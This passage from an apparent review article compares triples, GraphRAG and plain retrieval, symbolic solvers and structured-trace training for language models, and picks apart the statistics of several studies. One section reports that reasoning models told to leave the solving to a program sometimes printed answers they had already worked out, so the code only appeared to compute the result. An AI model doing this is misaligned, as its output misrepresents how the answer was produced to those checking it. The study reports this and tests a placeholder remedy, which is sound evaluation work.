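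Huang calls the office-supply file a control and "not a harmless placebo", since unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. Relevant instructions can lower performance more. In data cleaning, 57.1% of tasks passed without a file, 52.4% with the office-supply file and 50.8% with the generated one. One task required filling in missing ages with the median, but the generated file's notes recommended copying the previous value, and the output followed them.

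This result doesn't carry over directly to triples. Huang's tasks involve code, calculations and data formats. The files contain general procedures, while triples state the particular facts that a question needs. Most of the tasks also left little room for a difference. Without any file, models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and another 11 tasks less than 30% of the time.

The test also lacked a positive control, meaning an addition that ought to help. Huang cites an earlier benchmark in which instruction files written by people raised performance by 16.2 points, but didn't try such files on these tasks, so it's unclear whether even a useful file could have raised performance on them. For triples, a suitable positive control would be a set checked by a person against the passage. If even those don't raise accuracy, the model probably didn't need triples for those questions,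 and testing an automatic extractor on them would reveal little about its quality.

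## Retrieving triples or retrieving text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had already chosen the passages or triples for each question, but a working system has to find them among thousands or millions of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages or facts from a store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Triples have worked much better when the program uses them to find passages for the model to read than when it gives them to the model in place of passages.

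### Searching by similarity and searching by links

Plain RAG first cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then turns the user's question into a vector too and puts the chunks with the closest vectors, often ten, into the prompt.

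Retrieving text chunks can fail on multi-hop questions, such as one about where the director of *The Salt Road* was born. Suppose one document names Ana Petri as the director and another gives her birthplace without mentioning the film. A chunk about the film's composer and Graz may then rank above the one with her birthplace.

To prepare for this, graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, uses a language model to extract entities and relations from every chunk. A program merges repeated mentions, so the two documents about Ana Petri link to the same node. It then stores vectors for the entities. Some systems also group closely connected entities into "communities" and have a language model summarise each one.

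The program matches the question to entities in the graph and follows links from them. *The Salt Road* links to Ana Petri, and Ana Petri links to Lund, so a program that stops after one link would miss the answer. Some systems use personalised PageRank, which simulates a walker who follows links at random but keeps jumping back to the question's entities. The more often the walker visits an entity, the higher the program ranks the chunks that mention it.

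Systems differ most in what they finally put in the prompt, which may be triples, the original chunks, entity descriptions, community summaries or a mixture.

### What the model should read

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared these options on the same document collections, using Llama 3.1 8B to answer the questions. Natural Questions contains questions from Google users, most of which need only one fact to answer. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions about news articles.

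| How the program searches | What the model reads | Natural Questions (F1, %) | HotpotQA (F1, %) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity (plain RAG) | Chunks | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| By links | Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| By links | Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| By links (HippoRAG2) | Chunks | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| By entity (local search) | Entity descriptions, relations and community summaries | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
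| By community (global search) | High-level summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |

Triples alone did worst on all three sets, largely because the answer was often missing. On HotpotQA, only 65.8% of the answers appeared as entities in the extracted graph. The search then missed more, so only 39.2% of the prompts contained the answer, compared with 88.6% for plain RAG. Adding the source text of the retrieved triples raised that share to 69.8%, but couldn't make up for triples from the wrong passages. In the KAPING tests, too, the gain from triples depended mostly on how often they contained the answer.

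Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*, rebuilt 12 graph-based systems and similarly found that keeping the original chunks is crucial for questions about specific facts. Three of the systems gave Llama 3 8B only facts from the graph. On PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, these three scored 17.1%, 45.6% and 47.7%, against 60.8% for plain RAG. The lowest score was below the 28.6% that Llama achieved without retrieval.

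RAPTOR, which uses no triples, was the best of the 12 on most of the factual sets. It groups similar chunks, has a language model summarise each group, then repeats this on the summaries and searches all the levels together. "Graph-based" therefore covers systems with very little in common, and a better score for one of them may not come from links between entities.

HippoRAG, the predecessor of HippoRAG2, is a better test of what links can add because it uses them only to choose chunks. On the MultiHop-RAG questions, it scored 53.8% against 50.6% for plain RAG and used fewer tokens per question (3,261 against 3,623). On PopQA and MuSiQue, it scored slightly lower than plain RAG.

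### The same comparison with equal numbers of tokens

Local search seems to beat plain RAG on multi-hop questions, but it gives the model much more text. It adds a description, relations and community summaries for each of ten entities. On MultiHop-RAG, this came to 9,770 tokens, compared with 3,631 for plain RAG's ten chunks.

Han and colleagues therefore reran plain RAG with enough extra chunks to make the two inputs about equally long, which would take roughly 27 chunks. Llama 3.1 70B answered the questions. The answer to an "inference" question is something that several articles describe, such as a person. "Temporal" questions are about the order of events, and "null" questions have no answer in the collection, so the correct reply is that the information is insufficient.

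| What the model reads (accuracy, %) | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Null | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chunks | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Chunks, matched in length to the graph | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o-mini | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |
| Local search, graph built by GPT-4o | 93.6 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

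With ten chunks, plain RAG answered 138 fewer questions correctly than local search on the GPT-4o-mini graph. When the two methods retrieved text of matched length, the difference was four questions. Nearly all of the graph's overall advantage therefore came from retrieving more text, even though longer inputs often lower accuracy.

The overall scores are nearly tied, but the results differ by type of question. The percentages imply that Llama correctly answered 31 more temporal questions and five more comparison questions with the graph, but 32 more inference questions with chunks. Han and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain the differences between the two methods. That is right for temporal questions, though extra chunks closed more than three-quarters of that gap, but it does little to defend the overall score.

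The last row of the table is better evidence for the graph. When GPT-4o built it, local search scored four points higher than the length-matched chunks. Han and colleagues don't give the length of these prompts, so the lengths may no longer match. Llama also read descriptions and summaries that GPT-4o had written, so a second model had already partly combined the articles. A fairer control would have GPT-4o summarise the chunks without building any links. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from the better graph, scoring 68.7% with it and 69.0% with the cheaper one.

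Tests of combining the two methods also need to control for prompt length. With the 70B model, putting the chunks and the graph's output in the same prompt raised accuracy on MultiHop-RAG by 6.4% over the better single method. The combined prompt is longer than either single-method prompt, and Han and colleagues didn't compare it with an equally long prompt of chunks.

### Where links help and where detail disappears

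Links are most useful when a question requires several documents about the same thing. To decide which of two events came first, a model needs an article about each, but the ten closest chunks may all be about one event. A graph can find both articles through an entity they share. Retrieving more chunks also makes it more likely that both articles are included, which may be why scores on temporal questions rose 18 points with a longer prompt.

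Summaries and descriptions lose small facts. On NovelQA's questions about minor details in whole novels, Llama 8B scored 55.3% with plain RAG, 46.9% with local search and 30.9% with global search. It scored 55.8% with HippoRAG2, presumably because it still read the original chunks. On NovelQA's multi-hop questions, plain RAG, local search and HippoRAG2 scored within a point of one another, so links don't always help when a question requires several facts.

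Global search also made the model much worse at recognising unanswerable questions. On MultiHop-RAG's null questions, Llama 8B scored 96.0% with plain RAG and 19.3% with global search. A high-level summary usually contains something on the right subject, which may lead the model to answer anyway.

### Judges that prefer the first answer and the longer one

Much of the enthusiasm for GraphRAG comes from its results on broad questions with no single right answer, such as what the main themes of a collection are. Researchers usually evaluate answers to these questions by having a language model pick the better of two systems' answers. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this procedure by comparing LightRAG, a popular graph-based system, with itself. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred one set of answers 90% of the time. Those answers were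 longer and always came first in the prompt.

Swapping the order of two answers could change the win rate by more than 30 percentage points. With the order balanced, a length difference of 25 tokens between answers of about 200 tokens could produce a win-rate gap of more than 50 points. Repeating the evaluation with the same questions sometimes changed the winner.

To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues had the judge score each pair in both orders, regenerated the shorter answer at about the length of the longer one, allowed ties and ran the whole evaluation 25 times. They also wrote new questions, because some produced by the usual method had no answer in the documents. One question for a Harry Potter novel was "Which quantitative methods can predict box office success?"

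LightRAG's developers had reported that it won 66.7% of comparisons with plain RAG on a collection of agriculture textbooks. After the corrections, it won 39.1%, and plain RAG did slightly better overall. Ties account for part of the drop. FastGraphRAG still beat plain RAG, but by less than ten points. Graph methods generally did better on larger collections.

These corrections may have introduced new biases. Zeng and colleagues generated their questions from entities and links in a knowledge graph, which could favour graph methods. They also replaced "diversity" with "relevance" as a judging criterion, which could hurt systems that give broad overviews. The small gains for GraphRAG are therefore more convincing than the exact ranking.

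Han and colleagues found the same problem with meeting summaries. GPT-4o judged local search more comprehensive than plain RAG in 97% of cases when local search's summary came first and in 12% when it came second. Order also affected GPT-5.4, but less. On average across both orders, GPT-5.4 judged global search more diverse than plain RAG in 57% of cases and more comprehensive in only 3%. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to choose winners on broad questions, so the same caution applies to their finding that graph methods often beat plain RAG on those questions.

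### Triples as addresses for documents

A triple without important details may still be enough to find the right document. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval*, tested this by replacing every document in a collection with triples that Llama 3.1 8B had extracted from it. They ran the same embedding model, BGE-large, on both versions of the collection and measured recall, the share of the necessary documents that the model found.

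| What the program searches (recall, %) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | MoreHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 60.5 | 58.4 | 33.4 | 47.6 |
| Extracted triples | 57.4 | 56.7 | 35.6 | 48.6 |

Average recall fell from 50.0% to 49.6%. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of information negligible, but they tested only document retrieval. The triple (The Salt Road, sold to, Norlight) omits the condition about the ending, but it would still lead a program to the sentence that states that condition. This may be why triples did well here and badly as evidence in Han and colleagues' tests, although the two studies also used different extractors.

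Zhang and colleagues' own system, ThinkGR, uses triples as document identifiers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to alternate between writing a short thought and a triple. Constrained decoding limits the model to triples in the collection, so each one points to at least one real document. At most 2.5% of the triples appear in more than one document, so nearly all identify a single document.

ThinkGR found 78.4% of the necessary documents on average, compared with 71.6% for the best competing system. A version trained to write triples without the thoughts, which can still name the bridge entity in a triple, found 73.5%. The thoughts made almost no difference on 2WikiMultihopQA but raised recall on MuSiQue from 53.2% to 64.0%.

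When Llama 3.3 70B answered questions from the documents each system had found, its average accuracy was again highest with ThinkGR's documents. The model read the documents themselves, so the result supports using triples to find text.

### What a graph costs

Plain RAG needs only one pass of an embedding model over the collection. Building a graph usually requires a language model to read every chunk and write out its entities and relations. For the MultiHop-RAG articles, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare plain RAG and 5,560 seconds to build the graph with community summaries.

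Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, measured the cost of building a graph from text with GPT-4o-mini. It came to $2.85 per million tokens with HippoRAG2 and $13.19 with Microsoft's GraphRAG, the original community-based system. At those rates, a billion tokens would cost about $2,850 or $13,190, and new or changed documents would add to that.

Searching can also be slow and use many tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, global search had a language model read many community summaries for each question. On one collection of news articles, it used about 354,000 tokens and took nearly nine minutes per question, compared with 1,680 tokens and nine seconds for plain RAG.

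Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gain Graph*, avoid using a language model to build the graph. Their system, G³RAG, links whole documents according to the angle θ between their vectors:

link weight = cos θ × sin θ

The cosine is high for documents on similar subjects, and the sine is high for documents that differ. The product is zero for identical or unrelated documents and greatest at 45 degrees, so the strongest links join documents that are related but don't repeat each other. These are the results on MuSiQue, where every system retrieved five documents and Llama 3.3 70B answered:

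| System | Tokens used to build the index (millions) | Time to build (minutes) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0 | under 30 | 46.2 |
| RAPTOR | 1.9 | under 200 | 28.9 |
| HippoRAG2 | 14.5 | under 300 | 47.6 |
| LightRAG | 86.8 | over 1,440 | 23.1 |
| G³RAG | 0 | under 30 | 52.3 |

The graph that used the most resources gave the worst answers. RAPTOR did badly here but very well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so these rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

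Almost half of G³RAG's gain over plain RAG comes from having a language model filter the first search results before the system follows any links. Averaged over MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, plain RAG scored 60.6%, plain RAG with the filter 63.4% and the full system 66.5%. Plain RAG with the filter also beat HippoRAG2 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, but HippoRAG2 was well ahead on 2WikiMultihopQA (70.6% against 63.4%), whose questions come partly from links in Wikidata.

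### When a model can search again

A model that can search repeatedly may not need a graph. It can search for the director of *The Salt Road*, read the name Ana Petri, and search for her birthplace. The model finds the link while answering, so nobody has to extract it from the whole collection beforehand.

Fan and colleagues compared text and graph retrieval with several such search agents, using Qwen2.5 models. With a single search, the best graph method beat plain RAG by 27.2 points on average across three multi-hop sets. With agents, the average gap was 21.6 points for Search-o1, 31.6 for GraphSearch and 25.6 for agents trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that repeated search narrows the gap but that graphs remain better for complex questions.

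However, plain RAG searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graphs covered only the passages supplied with the benchmark questions, which made graph retrieval far easier. On HotpotQA, the single-search gap was 27.7 points here but only 3 points between HippoRAG2 and plain RAG in Han and colleagues' tests, where both searched the same documents. The difference in collections probably explains much of the gap, although recall on HotpotQA was similar for both kinds of retrieval under Search-o1.

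Comparing the graph methods with each other avoids this problem, since they all covered the same passages. Under GraphSearch, HippoRAG2 beat RAPTOR by 18.5 points on HotpotQA and 8.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but the two were level on MuSiQue. This suggests links between entities can still help an agent, though the length of the retrieved text may explain part of the advantage. When Fan and colleagues measured both methods on Natural Questions, HippoRAG2 returned about four times as many tokens per search as RAPTOR.

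In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues replaced plain retrieval with G³RAG in two methods that alternate between searching and writing, using the same documents. Average F1 rose from 62.5% to 66.3% with one method and from 64.3% to 68.4% with the other. If the filter helped as much here as it did in a single search, the links added only about one point of F1.

*GRASP* (2026) reports much larger gains for an agent that searches a graph of short statements. The agent beat plain RAG by 23.9 points on MuSiQue and 37.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. But plain RAG searched only once, so these gains combine the benefits of the graph and of repeated searching. Splitting the question and retrieving text for each part, without a graph, gained about 17 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and lost 3 on MuSiQue.

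Better text search can also help an agent. *SAG2* (October 2026) starts with BM25, a standard method that ranks text by the words it shares with the query, then uses other models to score the evidence and add search terms. When the same agent, with the same budget, used other search methods instead, recall on MuSiQue fell by 7.8 points with ordinary BM25 and 7.4 points with vector search. The agent could search again, but that didn't make up for the weaker search tool.

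*GrepSeek* (2026) drops the vector index as well. It trains an agent to search the raw text for exact words. The agent scored highest on five of eight question sets, with particular gains on multi-hop questions. Once it has read the name "Ana Petri", it can search for that name and go directly to the sentence about Lund. The method can miss matches when spelling varies, such as when an accent is missing, and it can't rank results by relevance. The competing systems also retrieved text, so it is unclear whether a graph would have helped the same agent.

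## Handing the structure to a program

In nearly all the experiments so far, a language model read the triples or passages and worked out the answer itself. A model can instead translate the problem into code, logical formulas or facts in a fixed vocabulary, and let a program derive the answer. The program reliably follows every link it is given, so it also follows any that the model got wrong.

### From a sentence to a conclusion

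Suppose a prize is open only to films whose director was born in Sweden, and someone asks whether *The Salt Road* can enter. The model translates the passage and the prize's rule:

| Source | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Ana Petri directed The Salt Road. | directed_by(The Salt Road, Ana Petri) |
| Ana Petri was born in Lund. | born_in(Ana Petri, Lund) |
| General knowledge | located_in(Lund, Sweden) |
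| A film can enter if its director was born in Sweden. | If directed_by(F, P) and born_in(P, C) and located_in(C, Sweden), then can_enter(F) |

The single letters in the rule are variables. A rule engine searches for values that make all three conditions true at once. The first fact gives F = The Salt Road and P = Ana Petri, the second gives C = Lund, and the third places Lund in Sweden. The engine therefore derives can_enter(The Salt Road), and it will do so whenever it gets these facts and this rule.

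Suppose the model confuses the director's birthplace with the composer's and writes born_in(Ana Petri, Graz) and located_in(Graz, Austria). The third condition fails, so the program wrongly reports that the film can't enter. Every line is valid, so the engine doesn't stop with an error message, as it would if the model had left out a bracket. The program would give the same wrong answer if the model left out the fact that Lund is in Sweden, which isn't stated in the passage.

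*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why software can't detect all such errors. A translation is correct if it allows exactly the cases the user has in mind, and only the user knows what those are.

### Early systems

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) developed an early form of program-aided reasoning in *PAL*. In one of their examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes Python code that includes the lines `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` and `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`, and an interpreter runs it to get 8. With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, PAL raised accuracy from 65.6% with chain-of-thought to 72.0% on GSM8K, and from 23.1% to 61.2% on GSM-Hard, which has much larger numbers.

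To test whether the code or the interpreter was responsible, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the same kind of code and then give the answer itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, only slightly above the 19.7% for direct answers. The code alone barely helped Codex, probably because it contains no intermediate results. A chain-of-thought would include the bagels' $15 cost, while the code only includes the calculation for it. Running the code in the interpreter beat chain-of-thought by 6.4 points, a much smaller margin than its lead over code without the interpreter.

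The choice of variable names still mattered. When single letters replaced descriptive names such as "bagel_cost", accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain-of-thought. Variable names make no difference to an interpreter, so the descriptive ones must have helped the model write the right program.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to logic in *Logic-LM*. The model translates a problem into facts, rules and a query, or into constraints, and a solver suited to that kind of problem finds the answer. With GPT-4, this method beat chain-of-thought by 8 to 12 points on four of five datasets. The average gain over all five was about 5 points, while the paper's figure of 10.44% is an average of relative gains.

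A translation can be wrong without causing an error message. On PrOntoQA, the fifth dataset, all of GPT-4's translations ran, but only 83.2% gave the right answer, compared with 98.8% for chain-of-thought. On questions from a law school admission test, only 32.6% of the translations ran. The system answered the rest, about two-thirds, with chain-of-thought instead of a solver.

Pan and colleagues also let the model revise its translation after an error message. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, this raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among them fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can't help when a translation runs but misstates the problem, as when GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote a valid constraint that put Dan and Eve in the wrong order. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes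 another safeguard, used in the LINC system, which translates each problem several times and takes the most common answer. Voting can remove occasional mistakes, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Qing Lyu and colleagues (2023), belongs to the same family. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) lists it among the methods in which a model writes a program instead of steps in ordinary language. Such methods are faithful in the sense that running the program produces the answer. But the program doesn't show how the model arrived at it, and a reasoning model may have worked out the answer before writing any code.

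### Reasoning models often solve the problem first

Solvers seemed most useful for puzzles that require a lot of trial and error. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on Zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of them with chain-of-thought and 71.7% when it wrote Python constraints for a solver, with one worked example in the prompt.

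GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and reasoning models gain much less from solvers. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared solving a problem directly with writing a program to solve it, using Zebra-style puzzles and three kinds of scheduling problem. For four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, writing a program did worse than solving directly in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task. For two models without built-in reasoning, it did worse in four of eight.

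Most errors in meaning came from mistranslated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. Revising after an error message fixed most crashes, but it couldn't help when a program ran and produced a wrong schedule. Programs also got worse as problems grew, even though a solver can search far more combinations than a model can write out. Longer problems have more constraints to translate, and a single mistranslation can make the schedule wrong.

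A follow-up, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), examined what reasoning models write before the program. It used 2,000 replies from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. Although instructed to leave the solving to the program, the models tried out or ruled out possible values in their reasoning in 85% of replies, and reached a complete answer there in 77%.

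Usually the program then worked out the answer from scratch. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of their answer from the reasoning, and 47 of them printed an answer without computing it. When the answer in the reasoning was right, every printed answer passed. When it was wrong, all 19 of the printed answers that could be checked were wrong too, while 32% of the independent programs still got the right answer. Scoring only the output therefore doesn't show whether a solver computed the answer.

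To prevent the models from solving the problem themselves, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and gave the real values only to the finished program. This removed 97% of the tokens that two of the models spent on solving in two scheduling tasks. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +5.9. The models evidently didn't need to solve these problems in writing to produce a good program. Hiding the values tests execution more cleanly than comparing scores with and without a solver, because the model can't work out the answer itself.

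### What the rule engine added

In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026), Sadowski and Chudziak tried to separate the effect of execution from the effect of structured text. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, on 94 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds. The models had to decide whether evidence was hearsay, whether a scientific abstract described applying a method to a task, and whether a statement followed from a clinical trial's eligibility criteria.

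In structured decomposition, the model first identifies entities in the text and then decides which of a list of expert-defined facts hold for them. A rule engine then applies a rule to those facts. For example, a statement is hearsay if it was made out of court and is offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Testimony that Susan said Tom was in town is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that Tom was in town. Testimony that Arthur told Bill in English that Mary robbed a bank is not hearsay if a lawyer offers it only to prove that Arthur knew English. The model still has to do the hard part, which is judging what the statement is meant to prove, because the engine only checks that all the conditions hold.

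The ablation, SD-Direct, keeps the same definitions and both extraction steps but replaces the rule engine with one more model call, in which the model answers from the facts it has extracted. The few-shot baseline has four or five solved examples and no extraction. For F1, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. The last row shows the score of a program that always answers "yes".

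| Method | Hearsay (F1, %) | Method use (F1, %) | Clinical trials (F1, %) | Mean F1 (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 73.2 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 78.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 76.4 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| SD-Direct | 75.2 | 80.4 | 54.5 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Structured decomposition | 75.9 | 88.9 | 74.4 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Always "yes" | 60.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 49.6 |

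On average, extracting facts without an engine lowered F1 by 5.1 points compared with few-shot prompting, and adding the engine raised it by 9.7. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute the gain to applying the rule with an engine, which they call symbolic verification, and not to the structured prompts. The detailed results support this conclusion much less than the averages do.

About two-thirds of the 9.7 points come from the clinical questions, where the engine infers almost nothing. Its rule classifies a statement as following from the criteria if the model has already extracted the fact that it does. The engine therefore mostly passes on the model's own answer, while SD-Direct lets the model change it. With DeepSeek v3.2, F1 on these questions fell from 55.9% to 8.2% without the engine, so SD-Direct found at most four of the 47 true "yes" cases. A drop this large suggests that something went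 wrong in the extra call, and it is weak evidence about the value of logical inference.

On the scientific-methods questions, two of the 11 models account for more than three-quarters of the engine's advantage. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 94.4% with the engine and 49.3% without it, and DeepSeek scored 93.3% and 65.8%. The average difference across the other nine models was 2.4 points. On hearsay, the engine made almost no difference. For o3, mean F1 over the three tasks was 74.5% with few-shot prompting, 81.0% with SD-Direct and 84.7% with the engine, so most of o3's gain over few-shot prompting came without execution.

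The improvement over few-shot prompting also looks larger in F1 than in accuracy, which rose by only 1.6 points, or between one and two questions per set of 94. Structured decomposition raised recall from 69.0% to 84.7% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 79.4%, so the models answered "yes" more often. On the clinical questions, always answering "yes" would beat both chain-of-thought and SD-Direct on F1. A few-shot prompt that told models to answer "yes" in borderline cases might have achieved some of the same gain in F1.

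The reported p-value of 0.007 for the gain over few-shot prompting is also too low, because the test treats 33 model-task combinations as independent even though all 11 models answered the same questions. Structured decomposition used more model calls than few-shot prompting, and its prompts contained detailed expert hints, such as that "told his brother" indicates an out-of-court statement. SD-Direct had the same hints, so they can't explain why it scored lower than structured decomposition, but they may explain part of the gain over few-shot prompting.

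The study gives good reason to let a program combine facts once a model has extracted them, since asking the model again often made the results worse. But it doesn't establish that executing the program is why the full method beat ordinary prompting. A useful further control would be to give the model the expert definitions and the rule in a single prompt, with room to reason, and ask for the answer directly.

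### Where translation works and where it fails

Sadowski and Chudziak write that their method, structured decomposition, requires a rule that completely determines the answer and a text in which the model can find the facts it needs. To show what happens when a rule can't settle the answer, they used the method to diagnose upper respiratory infections from symptoms. It had an F1 of 14.5%, compared with 97.9% for few-shot prompting. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, so the diagnosis depends on probabilities that the rule left out.

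Longer lists of facts also create more opportunities for error. When Sadowski and Chudziak added an opposite for some facts, such as "in court" alongside "out of court", mean F1 fell from 79.8% to 74.8%. The best problems to hand to a program are therefore those with a short list of explicit conditions, or with exact arithmetic or a large search that a program can do more efficiently than a model. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) similarly limits its claims to problems whose constraints can be stated explicitly and where a solver's search can replace repeated model calls.

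Ordinary language often leaves part of the rule unstated. On EntailmentBank, a set of science questions that require combining several statements, He and Wang found that GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain-of-thought and 27.4% when it translated the statements into Prolog, a logic programming language. The Prolog prompt had no worked example, which probably lowered the score, since Prolog also did far worse on the Zebra puzzles without an example (28.9% against 58.8%). But some failures came from translating ordinary language, because the translations left out assumptions that a reader makes automatically and had trouble with nested clauses and with statements about what is possible or necessary.

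Formal mathematics has similar problems, even though its language is more precise. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) describes translations that reduce "if and only if" to a single direction. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited formal specifications for programming problems and found errors in meaning in 34 of them. The most common cause, in 21 of the 34, was misreading the description. One description required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but left unclear whether a single-digit month was acceptable. A formal specification has to settle such a question, while a person can leave it open until it matters. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating the result back into ordinary language can hide the mistake.

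The condition that cancelled the sale of *The Salt Road* if the studio cut the ending would be hard to translate for the same reason. A model would have to decide whether shortening the last scene by a few seconds counts as cutting the ending. A rule engine would apply either reading without error, but who owns the film could depend on which reading the model chose.

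## Training models on structured reasoning

Most of the methods described so far change a model's prompt or output but not its parameters. A developer can also train a model to write structured steps unprompted, using traces (written reasoning that leads to an answer) as training examples. Two sets of traces can differ in length, authorship and correctness as well as format, so a gain from structured training is at least as hard to explain as a gain from a structured prompt.

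### Imitating traces and rewarding answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies. For the *Salt Road* question, an example might contain the question, the two facts about Ana Petri and the answer "Lund". At each position, the model gives a probability to the token that comes next in the example, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this sum:

loss = − Σ log p(next token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

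Every token of the trace counts toward the training loss, so in a long trace the answer has very little weight. A larger model usually writes the traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes imitating a model such as DeepSeek-R1 as a practical way to give a smaller model strong reasoning without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning from answer rewards has no example to copy. The model writes several replies to the same question, and a program scores each by its final answer. The experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reply with the others in its group:

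advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four replies ends in "Lund" and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The correct reply then has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training makes every token of the correct reply more likely, including any false step it contains. If all four replies are wrong, the model has no difference in reward to learn from, which is one reason developers usually fine-tune it on traces first.

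### Attempts and conclusions

*Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning* (Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns better when its traces separate rough work from results. The researchers started with a million maths problems with ordinary traces. A program cut each trace wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a change of direction, and wrapped each piece in "try" tags. Llama-70B-Instruct then wrote a short conclusion for each piece, which went into "outcome" tags. In the *Salt Road* example, the model might consider the composer by mistake and correct itself within the "try" tags, and the "outcome" tags would contain "The director is Ana Petri."

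The average trace had about seven attempts of 689 tokens each, and the average conclusion had 103 tokens. The conclusions therefore lengthened the average trace by about 15%, or roughly 760 tokens.

Llama-Nemotron-8B averaged 71.0% across seven maths benchmarks after fine-tuning on ordinary traces and 73.6% after fine-tuning on structured ones. A version of Qwen2.5-7B went from 63.6% to 68.7% with the same change. This is a gain of 5.1 percentage points, and the 8.08% in the paper's abstract is the relative gain.

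Qwen solved five more questions on AMC23 and six more on AIME24, and those eleven account for 90% of the rise in its average. These two competition sets have only 40 and 30 questions, but each counts as much in the average as GSM8K, which has 1,319. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen's mean rose from 67.4% to 68.1%.

### Masks in place of conclusions

The conclusions add tokens as well as information. To separate their effects, Sarwar and colleagues trained Llama-Nemotron-8B on a third version of the traces, in which they replaced every token of each conclusion with a mask symbol. The attempts, tags, length and training compute stayed the same. Few studies of structured reasoning include a compute-matched control like this one.

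| Training traces (accuracy, %) | All seven benchmarks | AMC23 and AIME24 | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| With masks | 72.2 | 75.9 | 70.8 |
| With conclusions | 73.6 | 80.4 | 70.9 |

Masks produced 1.2 of the 2.6 points gained (46%), which leaves 1.4 points for the words of the conclusions. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that the words may add something that length alone doesn't.

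The split is much less certain than it looks, because about 93% of the gap between conclusions and masks comes from three questions, one in AMC23 and two in AIME24. On the five larger benchmarks, masks produced 1.8 of the 2.0 points gained. Masks tied with conclusions on MATH-500 and did better on OlympiadBench and TheoremQA.

A difference of three questions could easily be due to chance. In *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, Dong and Fan (2025) sampled replies from a small reasoning model with ten random seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME24 and 3.9 on AMC23. Sarwar and colleagues report only one score for each benchmark.

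It isn't clear why the masks helped either. The masked traces still have the tags and the division into attempts, so those or the extra tokens could be responsible. A model that has learned to write runs of masks may also get the benefit that filler tokens give some models when they answer. Training on traces with tags but no conclusions or masks would help settle this. The conclusions should also be tested without tags, because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them and the smaller model may have learned something about the problems from them.

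### Deleting the attempts

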